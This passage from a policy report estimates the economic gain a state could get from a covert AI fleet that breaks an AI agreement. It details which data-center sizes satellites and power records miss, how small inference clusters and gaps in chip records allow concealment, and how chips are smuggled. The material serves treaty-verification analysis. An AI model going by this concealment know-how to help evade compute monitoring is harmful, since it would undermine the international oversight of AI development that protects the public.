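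If the elasticity is one-half and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m), where s is the share of output that goes to a kind of work and m is how many times more of that work the economy has than before. Wages are 0.6 of output, so if cognitive workers earn half of all wages, their share is 0.3. The table compares the results for the United States at this elasticity with those at an elasticity of 1, where output is multiplied by m^0.3 (own arithmetic).

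| Amount of cognitive work, compared with before | Gain in output, elasticity 1 | Gain in output, elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times (7 million more digital workers) | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.3 times (24 million more) | 8% | 7% |
| 2 times | 23% | 18% |
| 10 times | 100% | 37% |
| 100 times | 298% | 42% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 43% |

Bottlenecks from complementary tasks hardly reduce the gain from 7 million digital workers if those workers are spread across all kinds of cognitive work, but they greatly reduce the gain from a workforce that multiplies cognitive work tenfold. They are therefore less of a concern for a state that wants to raise output by 1% than for one that hopes to transform its economy.

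Bottlenecks would limit what even a modest fleet could add to the economy if the AI could do only a few kinds of work. If software accounted for 2% of output and the AI workers could only write software, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of one-half (own arithmetic). Today's models are strongest at programming, so a covert fleet that used them would be closer to this case than to one where the AI workers were spread evenly across all kinds of work.

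### Hulten's rule

Economists can also estimate the gain from costs instead of workers. Under Hulten's rule, which the economist Charles Hulten set out in 1978, a country's productivity gain equals the affected tasks' share of output multiplied by the percentage saving in their cost. If a company spends $100, including $10 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 30% cheaper, the company can produce the same output for $3 less. That is 3% of its costs, which is 10% times 30%.

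The rule is accurate only for small changes, because it uses the task's share of output before the change. When tasks are complements, a task's share shrinks as the task becomes cheaper, so the rule overstates the gain from a large saving. The rule also leaves out new products and discoveries.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Experiments with AI writing and customer-service assistants suggested savings of about 27% in labor costs, or 14.4% of total costs after allowing for capital. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu considered even this too high,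 because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success.

The strength of Acemoglu's estimate is that it relies on measured savings rather than on technology that nobody has built. But the measurements are now old, and they came from chatbots that helped a person do a task, not from agents that could do most of the task themselves. The number of affected tasks and the saving on each may both have grown since.

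The ratings by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño allow a rough update. If the partly delegable 48.7% of work in rich countries accounts for the same share of wages, it represents 29% of output. Saving 25% of the cost of that work would raise productivity by 7%. If AI instead saved 90% of the cost of only the fully delegable tasks, the gain would be 1.4%, using their worldwide share of 2.5% (own arithmetic, with assumed savings). The results differ fivefold because the gain depends heavily on how well companies can use an AI that does most, but not all, of a task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, so a company that relied on it would have to divide long projects into many small pieces.

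A state that breaks an agreement gains only the savings beyond those permitted AI already offers. If permitted AI makes certain tasks 20% cheaper and the covert model would make them 30% cheaper, and those tasks make up 29% of output, the extra 10 percentage points would be a gain of 2.9% (own arithmetic).

### Could growth become much faster?

All of these estimates give a one-time gain from a fixed number of digital workers. The models that predict explosive growth add a feedback loop in which digital workers raise output, the country spends part of the increase on chips, and the chips run more digital workers. In ordinary growth models, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of people grows slowly. This limit disappears if chips can replace people in every task.

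If the loop doubled the 7 million digital workers in the United States every year, and each could do the work of an average worker, they would add about 2.4% to output in the first year. The gain would be small because there would still be few digital workers compared with people. In the fifth year, when their number grew from 112 million to 224 million, they would add about 23% in that year alone (own arithmetic).

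Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) includes this loop in more detail. In the model, investment in chips and software determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do, and the chips then supply labor for those tasks. Epoch AI notes that some tasks may need far more computing than others. Inference Magazine cites two growth estimates based on this kind of reasoning. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, gives a one-third chance of growth above 30% a year once AI can do every task. A paper by Epoch AI researchers puts the chance of such growth at about half.

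The best argument for this view is that it follows from ordinary economics if AI can do everything a worker can. Factories could then produce labor, and nobody has identified a law that would keep growth at 2%. Even AI that can do only some of a worker's tasks could speed up growth considerably. But full replacement is a strong assumption, and Epoch AI acknowledges that with current chips and costs, 7 million digital workers would be far too few for explosive growth even if they could replace people completely.

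Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the opposing case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They argue that machines have taken over much of farming, manufacturing and calculation without making growth explode because people still had to do other essential tasks and did not become much faster at them. They call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, automation does make growth accelerate, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

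Good evidence supports the mechanism. According to Inference Magazine, agriculture once made up 90% of output and now makes up 0.8%. As machines made food cheap, spending moved to health care, education and housing, which are harder to automate. The objection is that all previous machines left most thinking to people, whereas an AI that could also do the remaining tasks, or invent robots to do them, would remove the weak links that limited earlier automation.

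Pascual Restrepo examines that possibility in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and distinguishes work that is essential for growth from work the economy could do without. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the essential work, and from then on output grows with the supply of computing power. Restrepo and the weak-links economists therefore disagree more about whether any bottlenecks will remain than about how bottlenecks work.

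Even in Restrepo's economy, fast growth requires a rapidly growing supply of computing. A covert fleet that doubled every year, as in the example, would be 32 times its original size after five years.

An essay in Inference Magazine takes a position between the two sides. Its growth model suggests that AI could add 3–9% a year to growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end because of bottlenecks. That is high compared with earlier technologies. According to the essay, the steam engine added about 0.2% a year to productivity for twenty years and 0.38% a year for another twenty. The test level of one percentage point a year is therefore more than twice steam's peak contribution, and a covert model would have to add that much on top of any growth from permitted AI.

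### What the chips earn today

If about 480,000 H100-equivalents supported 7 million digital workers who added $770 billion to American output, the labor-based estimate implies that each chip would produce about $1.6 million a year (own arithmetic). That is a very high figure, and AI companies' revenue can be used to check it.

OpenAI's finance chief reported that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 million to 2.19 million). Dividing revenue by chips gives about $11,500 per chip a year, or about $9,000 to $16,000 across the interval. At the central rate, 500,000 chips would generate a little under $6 billion in revenue a year (own arithmetic), which is about 0.02% of American output.

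The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is fairly solid. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which can be converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's hardware specifications. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar number. However, the estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might add around 25% to the total, which would reduce the revenue per chip to about $9,200 (own arithmetic).

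Anthropic earned less per chip at the time. It started 2026 with annualized revenue of $9 billion and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or about $7,600 per chip. But its annualized revenue rose to $30 billion by the end of March. If its number of chips grew by 0% to 100% in those three months, it was earning between $12,600 and $25,200 per chip (own arithmetic). Demand for coding agents explains much of the increase, so revenue per chip may rise further as models become able to do more work.

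Even $25,200 is only about a sixtieth of $1.6 million. Research accounts for part of the gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so the chips that served customers earned about $23,000 each. That is still only about a seventieth of $1.6 million (own arithmetic).

Prices account for a larger part of the gap. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges for an hour of software work, GPT-5 costs about a fourteenth as much as an engineer. Competition keeps AI prices low, and customers keep the savings. Correcting for this price difference reduces the gap from seventyfold to about fivefold (own arithmetic).

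Free users could explain much of the rest. OpenAI has around a billion users and earns only about $20 per user a year (own arithmetic). Many of them ask for recipes or homework help, which adds nothing to measured output. The remaining reason is that customers won't pay a full salary for AI that does only part of a job.

A state with a covert fleet could avoid some of these losses. It could use all of its chips for inference, refuse to serve casual users and assign the AI to the most valuable work. It would also care about the full gain to the economy, not just the part that an AI company can charge for. Revenue per chip is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the value a well-run fleet would add. But the state would still face the model's limits, and finding the most valuable uses would be harder in secret than in an open market where millions of customers look for them.

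The two methods still give very different estimates. At OpenAI's revenue per chip, adding $300 billion to American output (the 1% test level) would take 26 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times OpenAI's whole fleet. The labor-based estimate is fewer than 200,000. Even the pessimistic method gives a noticeable gain for a small state, since $6 billion would be about 1% of a $600 billion economy, roughly the size of Singapore's (own arithmetic).

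### From faster tasks to higher output

Studies of people at work suggest that much of the gain from AI on individual tasks doesn't reach the final product. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, examined data on more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes into their programs. But review time per change rose by 91%, and Faros AI found no clear company-wide improvement. Review had become the kind of complementary task described above, which limits output.

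The effects were also small outside software. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no significant effect on pay or hours. Some companies may have produced more without paying more. Still, 3% is much less than the time saved in many controlled experiments, which usually test tasks that suit the AI.

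Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they are weaker evidence about what a current model could do. The latest employment figures are also inconclusive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American professional and business services, which include many of the jobs most exposed to AI, had 269,000 more positions in October 2026 than at their low a year earlier. This increase suggests that companies in the sector have not yet replaced workers on a large scale, but it is compatible either with AI that made these workers much more productive and increased demand for their services, or with AI that changed little.

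Slow results would fit the history of other technologies. Inference Magazine points out that electricity didn't overtake steam power in the American economy until almost four decades after the first commercial power station opened. Computers were on sale for many years before they visibly affected productivity. Companies had to redesign factories and offices before they could make good use of either technology.

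AI may spread faster, since it runs on computers and networks that companies already have. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a strong correlation (0.86) across 101 countries between the share of work that agents could do and the use of Anthropic's AI, which suggests that people are already trying it where it could do the work. But to turn that use into national output, companies also have to change who does what, connect the AI to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A covert model would require the same changes, and most of the people making them could not be told what they were working with.

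## How large a fleet of AI chips could stay hidden

To run a covert model, a state would need chips that other states did not know about. The number it could hide is limited by how large a single site can be before somebody notices it, how many such sites could all escape notice, and how many chips the state could get without leaving a record. Most research on verification is about single sites large enough for training, but economic use depends more on the total number of hidden chips across all sites.

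### What satellites and power records reveal

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which a data center has to release outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how conspicuous the cooling equipment is for data centers of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At that power, operators normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An analyst who sees a row of towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to look more closely.

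This clue disappears as sites get smaller. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the site looks the same from outside as a large share of ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could find most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

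The figure of 10,000 relies mainly on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that finds data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). They do not say how many large sites the sample contained, and a perfect score is weaker evidence if the sample was small. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in eight on average would still have a 7% chance of finding them all. The four misses are also weak evidence, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen (own arithmetic).

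A search program also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with a million buildings of the right size would have 1,000 false alarms to check (own arithmetic, with assumed numbers). More importantly, the test shows only that satellites can find large data centers whose owners aren't trying to hide them.

Electricity records provide a separate check. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while an office uses much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official US count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each (own arithmetic). A constant load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to inspect a site but does not prove it contains AI chips.

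Large data centers are few enough for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, which probably leaves out many in China. The same study put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data center.

Using several methods together helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites missed one site in five and electricity records missed half, only one site in ten would escape both, provided the failures were unrelated (own arithmetic, with assumed rates). Satellites need no permission, while utility records and low-flying aircraft require the cooperation of the suspected state, although other states could learn something from a refusal. Ground sensors that pick up vibrations can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the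 building first.

Public researchers can already learn a lot about known sites in other countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. But Huawei was not hiding the site, and measuring a known facility is much easier than finding an unknown one.

### When a state tries to hide a site

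Active concealment makes all of these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. The upper figure is a judgment about what a determined state could do and has no experimental support. They list active concealment among the questions that need more research.

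The true limit could be lower, because intelligence agencies have better images than the public does and can also intercept communications and recruit informants. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much smaller a site they could find. The limit could also be higher, because a state has far more resources for concealment than the companies whose sites the public studies examined. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes undersea sites as a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement.

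The 10,000 figure will also rise as chips improve. Satellites detect heat and electricity records show power use, so the limit is actually on power, at about 10 MW. If chips deliver about a third more computing per watt each year, close to the recent rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 24,000 in three years (own arithmetic). A verification system with the same sensors would therefore miss more computing each year.

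### Counting the chips that exist

Verifiers can roughly estimate the maximum size of a hidden fleet by subtracting the chips they can account for from the number that factories have made. This limit holds regardless of how well a state disguises its sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this method to data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these 3.36 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

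The word "chips" in these figures almost certainly means H100-equivalents. Epoch AI writes elsewhere that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that 300,000 were about a quarter of the computing that China had imported legally or produced itself. These shares imply totals of 22 million and 1.2 million (own arithmetic), which are close to the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Such a close match would be unlikely if one set counted physical chips, because many newer chips each equal more than two H100s.

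The world compute stock was therefore about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the unaccounted million was about 5% of it. The stock was much larger by late 2026. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the stock doubles every nine months, as the amount of capacity the industry adds does, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 and more than 300 million by the start of 2029 (own arithmetic). A 5% gap in the records would then be 16 million H100-equivalents. To keep the gap at one million, the accounting method would have to become much more accurate.

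A million is also only a rough limit. It would be too high for any single state if the untraced chips were divided among several countries and many small companies. But it could also be too low, because a traced chip has a known owner but not always a known location. If a company helped its government cheat, some of its traced chips could end up in the covert fleet. Koopmanschap and Barten also count only specialized AI chips, so their total excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

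Ownership records still help verifiers because they show how many chips a company should be able to present for inspection. For example, Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison showed that about 50,000 chips might be missing, but not where they were or whether there was an innocent explanation.

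Estimates of how many chips verifiers could locate vary greatly. Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers 15% of the stock of AI chips, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare. Both figures may be right, because Epoch AI cataloged only sites it could confirm from public sources, whereas an agreement would require owners to report their chips and let inspectors count them. But the 99% estimate describes where chips are now, before any state has had a reason to move them.

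### What smuggling shows

Smuggling into China provides the best evidence of how many chips can move without a proper record. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One started from indictments and press investigations, which described about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, accounted for almost 90% of that total (own arithmetic). Many of these allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for unreported smuggling.

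That last correction has the largest effect. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips are reported, with a median of 25%, so the number smuggled could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times the number reported. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

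The other estimate started with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. For 2025, it used a wider range for the number of sellers and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because they use some of the same reports and probably count some of the same chips.

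Smuggled chips may still be visible to China's rivals. Selling them inside China is legal, so buyers can use them openly and mention them in contracts. Foreign researchers have read many of these contracts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and traced a network of 374 companies.

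Some of the buyers' plans have been in the news. Tom's Hardware reported on 39 planned Chinese data centers that would use 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and on a large solar power tower in the area where most of them were being built. Nvidia has repeatedly denied that there are signs of large-scale diversion, and the plans do not show that the builders obtained the chips.

These records cover only a small part of the estimated total. The chips that C4ADS found in university contracts would not fill one small data center, so foreign governments may not know where most of the smuggled chips are. The 660,000 figure is best understood as the number of chips that can cross a border despite export controls. An unknown share of them could form a covert fleet.

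Smuggling might be harder or easier under an agreement. The traders in Epoch AI's database were evading rules that did not track each chip from the factory. A registry that recorded every chip's location would probably expose many missing shipments within months. However, a government planning to cheat could spend more and wait longer than these traders, which were private businesses seeking profit. A fleet of 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $9 billion at the value given in the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion for about 141,000. Resale prices 1.5 to 2 times as high would raise that to between $13 billion and $18 billion (own arithmetic). A large state could afford this, though financial investigators could detect payments of that size.

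### Chips made after an agreement begins

If verifiers can track every new chip, a state's covert fleet can contain only chips it set aside before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because the supply chain is so concentrated. They also think a secret factory could not currently make leading AI chips. If inspectors could not monitor a known factory, the agreement could require it to stop production.

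China is the hardest case because it has its own chip factories. Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover chips that are designed, made and sold within China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in a year, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia produced 20 million H100-equivalents in a year (a round figure for illustration), Huawei could still produce up to 800,000. If inspectors missed a tenth of those, China could add up to 80,000 H100-equivalents to a covert fleet every year (own arithmetic).

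Plan A would place foreign auditors in chip factories. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the factories would send chips only to licensed customers, and both the United States and China would take part in the auditing. Counting finished chips at a few known factories is much easier than searching a country for them later. Verifiers could also compare the number of memory units delivered to a factory with the number of chips that leave it, since the two counts should match.

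### The covert fleet in Plan A

The most detailed published estimates of a covert fleet come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In one branch, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide in the scenario at the start of 2029 (own arithmetic). According to *Plan A*, other states would very likely detect a project of this size eventually, but detection is not certain.

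The 500,000 is lower than the team's median estimate of what China could acquire. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as a reader quotes it in an online discussion, estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. If the world stock were 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million (own arithmetic). The median is 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that other states discover the fleet later.

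The supplement's estimate covers what China could acquire "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". Under that standard, the United States might suspect that hundreds of thousands of chips were missing and still be unable to prove it. If an agreement allowed inspections on suspicion, much weaker evidence could be enough to start a search, so the largest fleet that nobody suspected would be smaller than the estimate.

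*Introducing Plan A* says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Verifiers would find most of them in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The essay is the personal view of a contributor to the scenario. It applies the 98.5% to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips alone in another. At the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents of the world stock, but only about 28,000 of China's roughly 1.9 million, which includes the median estimate for smuggled chips (own arithmetic).

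The larger reading fits better with the supplement, whose range ends at 1.4% of the world total. It also means the covert fleet could contain much more than 1.5% of China's own chips. If China had a tenth of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, a covert fleet of 1.5 million would be 7.5% of its chips (my calculation, in which the one-tenth share is an assumption).

A covert fleet can be economically important even if it has only a small percentage of the world's chips. A project with 0.25% of them is at a severe disadvantage in a race to develop better AI, but for ordinary economic work, the absolute number of chips matters. A chip that drafts contracts or writes software produces the same amount whether the world has 20 million other chips or 200 million, so the same small percentage represents more potential labor as the world stock grows.

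### How much power the fleet would need

Published power figures differ mainly because they include different equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* gives 70 MW for 100,000 H100s, counting only the chips. The other server parts and the network connecting the servers raise this to about 150 MW, and denser, newer hardware could bring it to 200 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 MW per 10,000 chips, based on the data sheet for an Nvidia server, which would be 100 MW for 100,000.

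Newer chips need more power each but less for the same amount of computing. If 100,000 of them drew 200 megawatts and each counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents, they would need 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, imply about 1.1 kilowatts (own arithmetic). Epoch AI calculated the number of chips partly from the power, so this is not an independent check. For a fleet of H100s, 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip is reasonable, and a fleet of the newest chips could need somewhat less per H100-equivalent.

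The table applies that range to several fleet sizes. All the converted values are the report's own arithmetic.

| Fleet in H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Power | Share of the world stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Smallest site that satellites reliably find without concealment | 10–15 MW | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | Largest single site that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out | 100–150 MW | 0.5% |
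| 500,000 | Covert project in Plan A | 500–750 MW | 2.5% |
| 660,000 | Median estimate of chips smuggled into China | 660–990 MW | 3.3% |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate in the Plan A supplement, before detection | 1,500–2,250 MW | 7.4% |

In a large country, the fleet's total power demand might not stand out. A fleet of 500,000 chips would draw 500–750 MW, or 5–7% of the capacity of the American cryptocurrency mines in the official count (own arithmetic). The same load would be harder to hide in a small country. In either case, verifiers would learn more from unexplained demand at particular sites than from national totals.

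### Why the total is harder to hide than one site

A fleet of 500,000 chips would fill five sites of 100,000 or fifty sites of 10,000. Evidence that one site could escape detection does not show that all of them could. If each of the fifty sites had a 90% chance of staying hidden, there would be a 0.5% chance that all fifty did. If each had a 99% chance, that figure would be about 60%. With 500 sites of 1,000 chips, each would need a 99.9% chance for the figure to be about 60% (own arithmetic).

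This calculation assumes that the sites are discovered or missed independently, which is unlikely. The same builders, suppliers and officials might work on many of them, so one informant or purchasing record could expose several at once. But if verifiers tended to overlook one kind of building, they might miss every site of that kind. The calculation is still a useful warning against estimating the size of a hidden fleet by multiplying the largest single site that could stay hidden by an arbitrary number.

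Finding just one site would also give other states proof of a violation, and the equipment and documents inside could lead them to more sites. But the violator might keep part of its fleet running while the search continued. Whether discovery ended the economic benefit would then depend on how quickly the other states acted, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine.

A fleet of tens of thousands of H100-equivalents could plausibly remain hidden in a large country, because verifiers could not confidently rule out even a single site of that size. Hiding a few hundred thousand would require several very large sites or many smaller ones, and a substantial gap in the chip records. That is possible under the Plan A estimates, but it would depend on the country preparing before the agreement and on weak early accounting. A fleet of more than a million would be close to the total that Koopmanschap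 and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for worldwide, so one state would need to control almost all of those chips.

### A training fleet can also run the model

A fleet large enough to secretly train a powerful model would also be large enough to run many copies of it. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak training speed would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft, would take a little under five months (own arithmetic).

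The same run would take four years on 10,000 H100-equivalents and forty years on 1,000. A run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations would take about seven hours on 100,000 H100-equivalents and about five years on the 16 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites (own arithmetic).

Once training ended, the state could use all the same chips for inference. At thirteen H100s for each copy of a trillion-weight model, 100,000 H100s could hold about 7,700 copies. The fleet would be about a fifth the size of the one OpenAI used for inference in late 2025 (own arithmetic) and could run about 1.5 million digital workers at the central rate.

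Inference is also easier to keep running than training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour (own arithmetic). Technicians, who are potential witnesses, would have to be on hand constantly. During inference, a failed chip stops only the small group of chips that shares its copy of the weights.

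A state that already had a trained model would therefore not need a site large enough for training. Thirteen H100s would draw 13 to 20 kilowatts (own arithmetic), far too little for satellites or electricity records to single out. Verifiers trying to limit a fleet of such small groups would have to rely mainly on chip records and on people who knew about the project.

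## Comparing the fleet needed with the fleet that could be hidden

A state could keep a stolen model running on thirteen H100s, but at the central rate of 15 workers per chip they would do the work of only about 200 people. The number of chips needed for a larger amount of work follows from a simple formula:

chips needed = share of cognitive labor automated × cognitive workforce ÷ workers per chip

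The United States has 80 million cognitive workers, so a digital workforce 30% as large would have 24 million workers. At 15 digital workers per chip, it would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

### Automating 30% of cognitive labor

The table applies the formula to three countries, with Singapore as the small rich state. The low and high rates are the unrounded values behind the earlier figures of 0.8 and 600 workers per chip. All the results are this report's own calculations.

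| Country and digital workers needed | Low rate (0.83 per chip) | Central rate (15 per chip) | High rate (625 per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 24 million | 29 million chips | 1.6 million | 38,000 |
| China, 67.5 million | 81 million | 4.5 million | 108,000 |
| Singapore, 600,000 | 720,000 | 40,000 | 960 |

At the central rate, the two large countries could not hide the fleets they would need. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The United States would need a fleet slightly larger than that, and more than three times the size of the covert project in Plan A. China would need more than twice as many chips as it had in total at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones.

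At the low rate, the United States would need 29 million chips, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the growth of total capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that pace the world's stock probably passed 29 million in the spring of 2026 (own arithmetic). But a state would still have to hide about half of all the AI chips that existed in late 2026.

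The high rate reverses the conclusion for the United States, because 38,000 chips could fit in a single site that verifiers might miss. But that rate suits simple tasks such as translation, while nearly a third of a country's cognitive labor would also include much engineering, legal work and management.

A newer estimate suggests that the true rate for the best models may be below 15. An October 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, calculates from memory supply that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. If the world has 126 million to 220 million H100-equivalents by then, each could run 0.15 to 1.4 agents, or about 0.5 to 4 eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. That matches the central rate of 15 only if an agent does about 4 to 33 times as much in an hour as a person does (own arithmetic). This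 is possible for routine tasks, since agents often work faster than people. Epoch AI adds that the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so a state could get far more work from a fleet if it accepted a weaker model.

Small, rich states are the main exception. Singapore would need 40,000 chips at the central rate, which would draw 40 to 60 megawatts. A site that size would be harder to hide there than in a large country, so Singapore might have to put the chips abroad, where another government could find them.

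### What a hidden fleet could do

The same formula can also give the gain in output from a fleet of a given size. The table shows this for the four sizes that came up most often in estimates of what a state could hide. The gains are this report's own calculations, using the central rate and the simplest growth accounting.

| Covert fleet | Digital workers at the low, central and high rates | Share of US cognitive labor | Gain in US output | Gain in Chinese output |
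|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 / 150,000 / 6.3 million | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 83,000 / 1.5 million / 63 million | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 420,000 / 7.5 million / 310 million | 9% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 830,000 / 15 million / 625 million | 19% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

None of these fleets would automate 30% of cognitive labor in the United States at the central rate, and the largest would do less than 7% of China's. A fleet of 10,000 chips, about the largest that a state could hide in one place without much effort, would be too small to have a noticeable effect on either economy. But it would do 7.5% of Singapore's cognitive labor and raise its output by about 2% (own arithmetic).

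The 1% test gives a different result for the United States. A fleet of 500,000 chips would pass it easily, and one of 100,000 would reach about half the threshold. At the low rate, though, even a million chips would add only 0.3%.

### How many chips a 1% gain would take

Raising American output by 1% would take about 2.7 million digital workers, or 180,000 chips at the central rate. China would need about 800,000 chips and Singapore about 4,600 (own arithmetic). A well-prepared state might be able to hide 180,000 chips, although it would need several large sites or many small ones. A hidden fleet may therefore be large enough to produce a modest gain even where it is too small for mass automation.

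Bottlenecks raise these numbers if the AI can do only some kinds of cognitive work. The next table shows by how much, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one-half and that people in each kind of work earn average pay (own arithmetic).

| Share of US output from work the AI can do | Amount of that work needed, compared with before | Chips needed for 1% more output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (all cognitive labor) | 1.03 times | 180,000 |
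| 5% | 1.25 times | 220,000 |
| 2% | 1.98 times | 360,000 |
| 1% | 101 times | 18 million |

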